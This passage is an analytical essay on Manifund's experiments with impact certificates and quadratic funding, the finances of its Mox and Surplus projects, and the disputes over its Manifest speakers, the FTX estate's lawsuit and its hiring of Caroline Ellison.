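Manifund tried certificates in four more rounds. Open Philanthropy was offering $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI, and Manifund invited the entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings. Entrants offered shares in only five essays, none of which won a prize. In its review of 2023, Manifund rated this attempt two out of ten and the minigrants seven. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk had a $6,000 prize pool. A fund for projects that helped Manifold paid out about $10,000 a month for three months, so that investors would learn sooner how they were doing.

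The largest round came with Alexander's 2024 grants. He funded his favorite proposals directly and offered the others a place in an impact market, where Manifund lists 86 projects. EA Funds (which runs the LTFF), SFF and Alexander's own program agreed to act as later buyers. Investors would be paid in money they could only give to charity. The market was a hard test for certificates because Alexander had already funded the proposals he liked best. By spring 2024 Manifund was "less excited by impact certs than before". It had struggled to interest investors and had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

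Manifund mainly blamed a shortage of buyers. A certificate needs a founder, an investor and a later funder, and most donors would rather pay for future work than for something that already exists. If investors doubt that anyone will buy, they won't pay much at the start. Manifund therefore looked for a rich funder who would promise a large prize in advance. Governments and companies have made similar promises, called advance market commitments, to buy a product such as a vaccine if somebody makes it. Such a commitment is harder to write for AI safety, which has no agreed unit, than for a vaccine, where the buyer can specify the product and count the doses.

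A related objection is that buyers may pay for work people would have done anyway, such as the Base Rate Times. One reader suggested limiting a market to, say, the graduates of one fellowship. Chen thought this reasonable but said that at some point such a market becomes an ordinary prize. He hoped for one system that could value all kinds of good work.

Certificates could also encourage harmful projects. Suppose a project costs $10,000 and is equally likely to do $40,000 worth of good or $100,000 worth of harm. On average it does $30,000 of harm, so nobody should fund it. But an investor who buys the whole certificate for $10,000 gets either $40,000 or nothing, and doubles her money on average, because she doesn't have to pay for the harm. A later buyer could discourage this by paying only the project's expected value when it started, counting the possible harm. That would work if investors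 believed it, but the buyer would again have to judge how risky a proposal had looked, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. The danger was small in a round about forecasting tools, but it would be serious in AI safety, where a project might publish research that makes dangerous systems easier to build.

### EA Community Choice

In August 2024 Manifund tried another way to let people other than grantmakers decide what to fund. *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (Chen, 2024) offered members of the effective altruism community $100,000 to give to projects that had helped them, and another $100,000 to match their donations. An anonymous donor supplied both sums. Anyone could claim $100, plus $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, such as organizing a local group or pledging 10% of one's income.

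Chen shared out the match by quadratic funding, a rule that favors many small donors over a few large ones. Each project gets a score:

score = (√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ)²

Here d₁ to dₙ are the amounts its donors gave. A project's share of the pool is its score divided by the total of all scores. If 100 people give $1 each, the score is 100², or 10,000. If one person gives $100, the score is 10², or 100. If these were the only two projects, the first would get about $99,000 of the match and the second about $1,000, even though each raised $100.

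Quadratic matching is meant to correct for donors usually giving too little to a public good, since each pays the full cost of her gift but gets only a fraction of the benefit. The match covers this shortfall, which grows with the number of donors. Chen called the rule theoretically optimal and admitted that Manifund's staff were "suckers for elegant theory".

The theory assumes that the pool can grow to whatever size the formula requires. With a fixed pool, a larger match for one project leaves less for the others, and a commenter called harfe showed that donors may then do better by misstating their preferences. Suppose three people have $1 each and the pool is $3. The first gives to B and the second to C. The third values A and B equally and thinks C is useless. If she splits her dollar evenly between A and B, they receive $2.32 of the match in total. If she gives it all to B, they receive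 $2.40. Ross Rheingans-Yoo replied that the error is small when each project is a small part of the round, as most of the 79 projects were.

Collusion matters more. Suppose two project leaders have $100 each. If each gives it all to her own project, both projects score 100. If each gives $50 to each project, both projects still receive $100 but score (√50 + √50)², or 200. Ten leaders who split their money evenly among all ten projects would multiply their scores by ten. One person could do the same with ten fake accounts.

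Chen conceded that quadratic funding was open to collusion and hard to use. To guard against abuse, he relied on trust, public donations, checks on suspicious sign-ups and the right to change the results. Nobody could keep the money for themselves, and the sums were small. For a future round, he considered asking people to stake $10 of their own money, which they would lose if they lied about their involvement. These precautions were adequate against fraud at this scale, but the rules on cooperation were unclear. When one commenter described vote-swapping as a possible abuse, Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, replied that he would have assumed it was basically fine.

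Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants. The money for voters ran out within hours. Entrants ranged from the forum LessWrong to a group that wanted help with the Slack fees for its thousand monthly members. One voter discussed the projects with his partner and published their notes as *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*. He thought the round had revealed a lot of untapped wisdom in the community. Notes like theirs may have been the round's most useful product, since a match alone shows only that people liked a project.

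By October, Chen was paying out the grants. In Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, he promised a write-up "someday" and mentioned that the investor Marc Andreessen had given $32,000 to one of the projects. Under the quadratic rule, a $32,000 gift adds about as much to the sum of square roots as 179 people giving $1 each.

Chen chose quadratic funding partly to interest people in unusual ways of giving, and said he would be open to another rule next time. The method suits projects whose users can judge them, such as local groups and conferences. It works poorly for technical research, because a good paper may help everyone even if only twenty people can tell it is good.

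### Chen's verdict in 2026

In 2026 Chen offered to lead a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers, but nobody signed up. He later wrote that Manifund's plan to prove the idea through small trials had not worked. At that scale, he said, the system "isn't really worth the complication", because people with the judgment of good startup investors are scarce and coordinating everyone takes a lot of work. He thought AI might now reduce the work of pricing unusual assets such as certificates.

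Chen still called impact markets the best known system for coordinating philanthropy at scale. The small trials neither refute nor support this, since a market with one buyer and a $31,000 budget lacks most of what makes markets useful. Chen's case rests on an analogy with technology investing, where markets coordinate trillions of dollars. But investors there can count on customers, stock market investors and larger companies to buy what they have funded.

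For now, Manifund plans to run demonstrations with pretend money. It would publish estimates of how much good funds have done and try to convince donors that its figures are better than anyone else's. Chen compared this to the early work of GiveWell, which won donors' trust by publishing its reasoning about charities. He also suggested, apparently only half joking, that the final buyer of impact would be God or a benevolent superintelligence.

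### Shares in place of certificates

As a practical substitute for impact certificates, Chen suggests that founders start ordinary companies. In the earlier example, investors would pay $10,000 for half the company's shares. A large funder could later award the company a $40,000 prize for its work, or buy the investors' shares for more than they paid. This serves the same purpose as a certificate, under laws and customs that investors already understand. Founders can also form a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

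In *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol N and Austin Chen (2026) made the wider case for starting companies. Chen noted that Carol N was the main author. They argued that companies can grow faster by selling shares and reinvesting revenue, and can offer shares to new hires. They added that customers react within days, whereas a charity may wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds. They did not claim that profit proves a company is doing good, and they admitted that the law does little to make public benefit corporations put the public first.

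A company gives up tax-deductible donations. With the deduction, a donor taxed at 37% can give a charity 1/(1 − 0.37), or about $1.59, for each dollar of after-tax cost. The essay argues that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth more. The arithmetic is right, since 10% of a ninefold gain is 90%, compared with 59% from the deduction, and the break-even chance is about 6.5%. But the 10% is an assumption, and the comparison also assumes that an organization ten times as large does ten times as much good.

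Ben Stewart, who works at the philanthropic adviser Longview but was giving his own views, challenged that assumption in the comments. He argued that exceptional profits and exceptional good each demand single-minded effort, and that the actions that produce one will rarely produce the other. In his view, a donor has no reason to fund a profitable company that does little good, and a company that does good without making much money might as well be a charity. He also thought it was an odd time to give up on charities, just as donations to them were about to become plentiful.

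Chen replied that companies are much better than charities at giving individuals credit for success. A founder who sells a startup has money and experience to put into the next one, but the founder of an excellent charity has to persuade a donor again. Stewart agreed that charities reward success badly, but doubted that executives' pay measures what they contributed. Chen's point still partly holds, because even a badly measured reward lets some successful founders fund projects without asking permission.

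The essay also argued that funding could grow a hundredfold but the number of grantmakers could not. Stewart had the better argument on this point. He roughly estimated that venture capital firms invest $4 million to $8 million a year per employee, while Coefficient Giving grants about $5.9 million per employee. On those figures, venture capital handles more money mainly because it employs more people, so copying it would still require finding more people.

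Chen's proposal is hardest to apply to research that has no customer. Timaeus, which regrantors funded in 2023, publishes its findings about neural networks for anyone to use. As a company, it would have needed somebody to pay for work that was already free in order to give its investors a return. AI companies might buy some related tools, but a group that depends on them for income is badly placed to criticize them. The essay itself describes charities as better suited to published research, watchdogs, public advocacy and work for those who cannot pay, such as animals, and these categories cover a large part of AI safety.

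Chen proposes that large funders such as Coefficient Giving pay for this work through prizes and retroactive funding. He acknowledged that teams of skilled grantmakers would have to work out what had happened and how to count it. But investors' returns would then again depend on the later opinion of one or two philanthropists. Shares solve the legal and accounting problems of certificates but not the shortage of buyers. Companies work well for tools and services that someone will pay for, but much less well for basic research.

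### Surplus and Mox

Chen now wants to help people build tools and services. In 2026 he launched Surplus, an incubator for software projects in effective altruism and AI safety. In his conversation with Oliver Habryka, he said he wanted projects that would use AI to help people reason and cooperate, projects that would explain ideas about AI to the public, and projects that would provide infrastructure for the community, such as a better grants process. He expected that newly funded charities would need many services and that companies could sell these to them at a fair price.

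Much of that revenue would come indirectly from donors. Still, a charity that pays for a service from its own budget has a reason to ask whether the service is any good. Habryka said he had advised about two dozen people against starting incubators, usually because they had never built anything valuable in the field, but he was tentatively excited about Chen's.

Mox, a coworking and events space in San Francisco, is an earlier and more expensive attempt to help new projects. Chen wondered why so much AI work happened in San Francisco while the AI safety hubs were across the bay in Berkeley. The people who ran those hubs told him they hoped someone else would open one in the city. Manifund put in $300,000, and Mox opened on 15 February 2025. In his first fundraising appeal, Chen listed reasons for doubt, including that coworking spaces are bad businesses and that several similar ones had failed.

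He also invited donors to treat their gifts as purchases of an impact certificate that valued Mox at $8 million, so $80,000 would buy about 1% of the credit for whatever Mox achieved. He based the valuation on comparisons with startups and other hubs, including estimates by AI chatbots, and warned that the certificate might never be worth anything. No later buyer had promised to pay for it, so a donor would have been wise to value it at zero.

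After a year, Mox had 183 members, 15 private offices and four floors, and it had hosted 377 events, according to Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says* (2026). It also hosted an accelerator for AI safety startups and developed its own fellowship for people making videos about AI safety. Mox was spending about $1.2 million a year, less than the $1.6 million that Chen had called the minimum. These figures show that people wanted the space, but they don't measure how much of the work done there would have happened elsewhere.

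Mox earned about $600,000 in that time, or roughly half its costs. Grants, including $500,000 from Manifund, covered the rest. For 2026 it projected revenue of $1.4 million and costs of $1.5 million. It also expected costs to settle at about $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, so revenue would have to keep growing to stay close to costs. In March it asked donors for $450,000.

In July, Chen wrote that fundraising for Mox and Surplus was stuck in "funder chicken", in which each funder asked why another wasn't paying while weeks or months went by. Mox had also applied to SFF. Both projects were still part of Manifund's work later that year, when he wrote his verdict on impact markets.

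## Public grantmaking, and the disputes over Manifest, FTX money and Caroline Ellison

In the March appeal for money, Manifund linked to a spreadsheet of Mox's monthly income and spending, so anyone can check the figures. Manifund publishes most of its other work too. Its site shows proposals, regrantors' reasons for their grants and comments from people who disagree, and it posts its source code, data and accounts. When regranting began in 2023, Chen wrote that in an ideal world almost no information about grants would be private, except perhaps dangerous knowledge such as how to build a bomb.

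He thought this attitude had been very good for Manifold. He argued that in charity, openness also gives grantees a track record to show the next funder and lets other funders learn from the reasoning behind a grant. Timaeus's experience is some evidence for this, since Jesse Hoogland credits the regrantors' public support with helping to win over SFF.

### What applicants lose

Ozzie Gooen, who had worked with the LTFF, welcomed the regranting program but expected that some details, such as one applicant's medical expenses, should eventually go only to donors. Chen admitted his view was unusual. He wasn't very worried, because Manifund was one small funder among many and people could apply elsewhere. He put the chance of changing course within a year at perhaps 30%, depending on what grantees, regrantors and donors told him.

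Gooen also wanted private channels where donors could question their regrantors, and public ratings of how pleasant each regrantor was to deal with. Chen doubted that his main donor had time to chat and suggested weekly updates instead. He liked the idea of ratings and said one of his pet ideas was a "Yelp for EA orgs".

Another commenter pointed out that public proposals are riskier for some applicants than others. A future employer who searches for John Smith will probably never find his grant application, but someone with a rare name is easier to find and may decide not to apply. Manifund would then lose good applicants for a reason unrelated to their projects. The commenter suggested making proposals harder to find through a name search. That seems a better compromise than Chen's, since people who come to the site to judge a grant could still read everything.

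Privacy also made it harder for Manifund to work with other funders. *Manifold Markets' Caleb Austin on Manifund processing EA Funds*, notes on whether Manifund could handle grants for EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, lists private grants as an obstacle because making every grant public from the start would be a big change for applicants. One option was to keep EA Funds' application form and bring in Manifund only once a grant had been made.

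An open site also attracts many bad proposals. Chen has written that Manifund receives so many poor AI-written submissions that it now uses Pangram, an AI-text detector, to flag projects and make some less visible. The filter can penalize people who write in a second language. A Chinese-speaking student's AI-written proposal put Chen off, but he gave the student a small grant after some discussion.

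### Praising projects in public

Manifund's newsletter on the first week of regranting shows what public discussion can add and why it makes people uncomfortable. Chen listed some favorite proposals that still needed money, including one from Holly Elmore, who wanted to organize a movement for a moratorium on AI. He wrote that she had a "stellar track record" at the research group Rethink Priorities and at Harvard's effective altruism group.

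One reader, a self-described fan of Elmore, called this hagiography. He doubted that Chen knew her work at Harvard, and did not think that starting an online fundraiser, which Chen had praised as entrepreneurial, was much evidence of ability. He was also uneasy about one-sided praise in a request for money. Chen thought the complaint was a weird nitpick, since they both liked her work, and asked what they actually disagreed about. He predicted that a year after funding her, they would be happy they had. The reader replied that Elmore would probably fail, because most advocacy does, but that Chen would probably still think the grant was reasonable.

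Elmore then joined the discussion and said the criticism was valid and important, and that her work at Rethink Priorities had not been unusually impactful. A private process would probably not have produced such a frank correction from an applicant. But she had to make it in front of possible donors, and not every applicant would be so gracious.

Another reader said that hype made him less likely to give, because he had no time to work out how much to discount it. Chen's forecast did not help him much, since it was about how the funders would feel. The same newsletter included a better idea, a prediction market Chen had opened on whether Lantern Bioworks, a company trying to prevent tooth decay, would succeed if it got funding. Unlike hype, a public forecast of a project's results is something a donor can check later.

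### Trace and the cost of a viewer's minute

*Manifund's Trace* brings the same openness to the rest of the field with a database of AI safety grants gathered from public sources. Users can browse it by grant, funder or recipient, so a regrantor could see who else has supported an applicant. But it can include only publicly disclosed information, and even Coefficient Giving's own database has gaps.

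It is much easier to find out where money went than what it achieved. In global health, GiveWell lets readers change the assumptions behind its cost-effectiveness estimates. In 2025 the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch began what he called a first attempt at a "GiveWell for AI safety", and Chen helped look into the data. Abramovitch complained that people in AI safety rarely calculated cost-effectiveness and often relied on the argument that the future is so large that any work to protect it must be worthwhile.

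He started with YouTube videos because their audiences are easy to count. He measured quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. A script collected the views and length of each video on a channel. He assumed people watched 33% of a video on average unless the creator gave him better figures. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the salary the creator could have earned elsewhere, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

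Suppose a 15-minute video gets 100,000 views and costs $20,000 to make, of which advertising recovers $5,000. Before any adjustment for quality, the calculation is:

100,000 × 15 × 0.33 = 495,000 viewer-minutes

495,000 ÷ ($20,000 − $5,000) = 33 viewer-minutes per dollar

If advertising had recovered $19,000, the same video with the same audience would have scored 495 viewer-minutes per dollar. As income approaches cost, the figure grows without limit, so a dull channel that almost breaks even can beat an excellent one that needs donations. This method makes sense for measuring how much viewing each donated dollar buys, but it is a poor guide to what the next dollar would buy. Abramovitch said he was open to treating revenue differently.

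The result depends mostly on the adjustment for quality, because a minute watched by someone who then changes career is worth far more than a minute watched by someone half asleep, and YouTube counts both the same. Technical research and policy work are harder still to evaluate, because they have no agreed equivalent of the viewer-minute. Chen later said that Manifund had tried this kind of evaluation only very briefly and that few people had the talent for it. He wished Coefficient Giving would publish its internal estimates for grants above $10 million, which he thought would be much better than nothing. Its staff probably make such estimates already, so publishing them would take little extra work and would improve on Abramovitch's start.

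### Speakers at Manifest

Chen has been as open about whom he invites to events as about what he publishes, and the invitations have caused him more trouble. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that Manifest, Manifold's forecasting conference in Berkeley, had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism. One guest was Richard Hanania, a political writer who had acknowledged in 2023 that he once published racist articles under a pseudonym. Critics in effective altruism feared that such guests would drive other people away and damage the movement's reputation.

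The argument resumed in 2026, when a critic compared the invitation to Chen's decision to hire Caroline Ellison. Chen said he felt "somewhat vindicated" about Hanania, who had since supported the Shrimp Welfare Project and immigration, condemned racism and criticized many of Donald Trump's actions. Chen also believed that meeting a trans person at Manifest had led Hanania to reconsider some of his views on trans people. He did not claim much credit for these changes and cited them mainly as a sign that he had judged Hanania well. He still found some of Hanania's posts inflammatory and distasteful.

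Hanania's later record is a reason to think that Chen saw something in him that others missed. But the critics were partly concerned about people who would stay away from Manifest, and those people missed out whether or not Hanania improved. Hanania is also only one guest, and his views moved in a direction Chen liked. The case for inviting controversial speakers depends on how all of them turned out, and on who declined to come because of them.

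### The Future Fund's $500,000

Manifold's traders could give mana to charity, and in 2022 the FTX Future Fund granted $500,000 to pay for these donations in dollars. Successful traders chose which charities received the money. The program ran for about two years and, according to Chen, distributed most of the grant. He lists the three largest recipients as GiveWell (about $61,000), the LTFF (about $38,000) and Rethink Priorities (about $27,000), which together received about a quarter of the original grant.

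After FTX collapsed, its estate tried to recover money for creditors. US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some payments that a company made before it collapsed, for example if the company made them to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. Lawyers call these payments "fraudulent transfers", even when the recipient did nothing dishonest. Donations are an obvious target because the donor gets nothing that creditors could sell. A charity that has already spent the money may still have to pay it back.

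The FTX estate's complaint of 8 November 2024 against Manifold Markets Inc., the prediction-market company, concerns $508,000 (OffshoreAlert, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc*, 2024). *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the estate added Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit now known as Manifund, as a defendant and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. The extra $1 million may relate to the Future Fund's seed funding for Manifold Markets, which Chen has mentioned separately.

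Chen says Manifund offered to return whatever remained of the $500,000. Most of it had already gone to charities. The estate has not settled, and he expected the case to last for months at least. He has written a private letter about the dispute, which he shares on condition that people check with him before passing it on. He has said more than most people would if their organizations were being sued, but the lawsuit has clearly limited what he is willing to publish.

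Other groups in effective altruism also gave money back. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed many of the movement's projects, paid the estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. Lightcone, Oliver Habryka's organization, received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund and returned about $1.7 million, or 40%. Chen estimated that it paid perhaps another $600,000 in legal fees. If Manifund returned the same share, it would give back about $200,000 of the $500,000.

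Even that would be hard to afford. After the news about Ellison broke, Chen wrote that Manifund held an estimated $6 million to $8 million, but that most of this belonged to donors' accounts or particular projects. About $400,000 was free to spend on anything, and it would last only three to six months, mainly because of Mox's costs. Most of Manifund's income comes from its 5% fee, and Coefficient Giving has never given it a grant. Manifund moves about $10 million a year, so even if every donor paid the fee, a full year's fees would only just cover $500,000.

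A separate dispute concerns money that FTX owed to Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former trader whom FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had recruited to help with the company's giving. Rheingans-Yoo wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to charity, and the trust that now runs the FTX estate objected. *Bloomberg Law's Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025) named the recipient as Manifold for Charity. The trust lost in bankruptcy court in January 2026 and, according to headlines in *Law360's US Coverage*, faced sanctions. *Bloomberg Law's FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reported that the trust then appealed, but named the recipient as 1Day Sooner, a different nonprofit. The ruling does not decide whether Manifund must repay its own grant.

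### Caroline Ellison joins Manifund

Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm at the center of the FTX fraud. She pleaded guilty, testified at trial and received a two-year sentence. She left prison in January 2026, by Piancey's account. Chen liked her blog and invited her to Manifest that year because he wanted to meet her. At the conference, she asked about joining his team.

On 11 September, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) revealed that "Carol", who had spent two months writing for Manifund and helping its users, was Ellison. She was therefore also the main author of *Don't default to nonprofit*, the essay on companies that Ben Stewart had debated with Chen.

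Chen said he hired Ellison partly because he felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had inspired much of Manifund's work, helped finance Manifold and paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism. He also believed in redemption, and noted that Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her sentence. Manifund also needed skilled people, and she had already built a tool that compared its financial records and found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth five or six figures.

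He apologized for the pseudonym, calling it a "minor deception", and admitted that Manifund had compromised on transparency. But he defended the decision, saying that famous people often work under another name. Ellison said she had not wanted a public announcement when Manifund might let her go a month later.

Her explanation is reasonable for the trial, which began on 13 July. She became a full-time employee on 10 August, and the explanation doesn't cover the following month, when donors and applicants still didn't know who she was. Chen usually argues for openness by saying that outsiders can look at the evidence and decide for themselves whom to trust. For those two months, they didn't know her identity, which many of them would have cared about more than any other fact.

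### The critics and the unpaid grant

Cate Hall called the hire "truly terrible judgment" in a comment on the announcement, and predicted that it would hurt the reputations of Manifund and other effective altruist organizations. A commenter called Electrace objected to how Chen had made the decision, writing that most of his reasons were personal and that building a tool to catch bad transactions was the least one should expect from someone in the job. Electrace also asked whether Chen had advertised the position or considered anyone else.

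Chen replied elsewhere that he had explained himself badly. He said his debt to the Future Fund had made him willing to consider someone so unpopular, but he had hired her because of her interview, her trial and Manifund's shortage of staff. A month of paid work is better evidence of skill than most interviews, but it doesn't show that she was the best person available, which was Electrace's question.

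Chen also invited skeptics to inspect Manifund's accounts and Ellison's individual changes to its code, which is more than most employers would offer. But Manifund looks after several million dollars for other people, and the announcement left out whether she could move that money and who would check her work. Briefly explaining these controls would have reassured donors more than Chen's praise of her character.

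Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's groups and conferences, accepted that Manifund could hire whom it liked. But he had concluded from FTX that the community trusted people too easily, and he feared that Manifund was repeating the mistake. He thought Ellison had not done the work to regain trust, and that she and Chen had used up trust that the whole community shared.

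Chen called CEA's response entirely reasonable and apologized for making CEA's work harder. He added that Manifund was a minor part of the movement, with two full-time staff and roughly 0.1% to 1% of the movement's spending, and that he had not expected Manifund's hire to represent everyone. But Manifund's size is a poor guide to the possible damage, because newspapers were always likely to care more about Ellison's name than about Manifund's budget.

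Piancey thought hiring Ellison looked bad for a charity that was still withholding money from FTX's creditors. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Manifund should give back the full $500,000. Chen replied that he was considering a large personal donation to help settle the lawsuit. He seemed open to repaying everything if the community would then accept Ellison's role, but worried that most people would still refuse to work with Manifund. He also asked why Manifund should pay $500,000 if the estate agreed to take less, and opened a poll on Manifold.

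The case for full repayment is that FTX gave away money it owed to others, and a cheap settlement doesn't change that. But GiveWell and the other charities have the money now, and Manifund can't take it from the accounts of unrelated donors, so repayment would require new donations that could otherwise fund new projects. If Manifund was going to hire Ellison, it would have been wiser to settle first. Chen felt indebted to the Future Fund, but that was an odd reason to help a former FTX executive while the FTX estate was still suing Manifund over the grant.

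Hall's prediction about other organizations soon came true in at least one case. In November, *Jacobin*'s *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) opened with a photograph of Ellison and a caption about her job at Manifund, although the article was about the whole movement. In it, Jacob Davis argued that effective altruism now mainly supports a small, privileged community around the technology industry. He pointed out that Coefficient Giving had put nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants into long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million into global health.

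Davis also argued that AI safety fails the movement's own tests for a good cause. He said that nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and that a field that includes Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion, is not short of money. The second argument is weak, because investors value Anthropic for the profits they expect from its AI, and very little of that sum is available to independent researchers. His spending figures sort grants by cause, so they can't show how many recipients were already part of the movement.

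The charge fits parts of Manifund better than the caption suggests. EA Community Choice gave members of the movement money to donate to projects that had helped them, and regrantors often fund people they already know. Such grants can still benefit outsiders if, for example, they fund a tool that might help people inspect AI models. Manifund names its grantees and publishes its regrantors' reasons, so a critic could count how many grants benefited outsiders.
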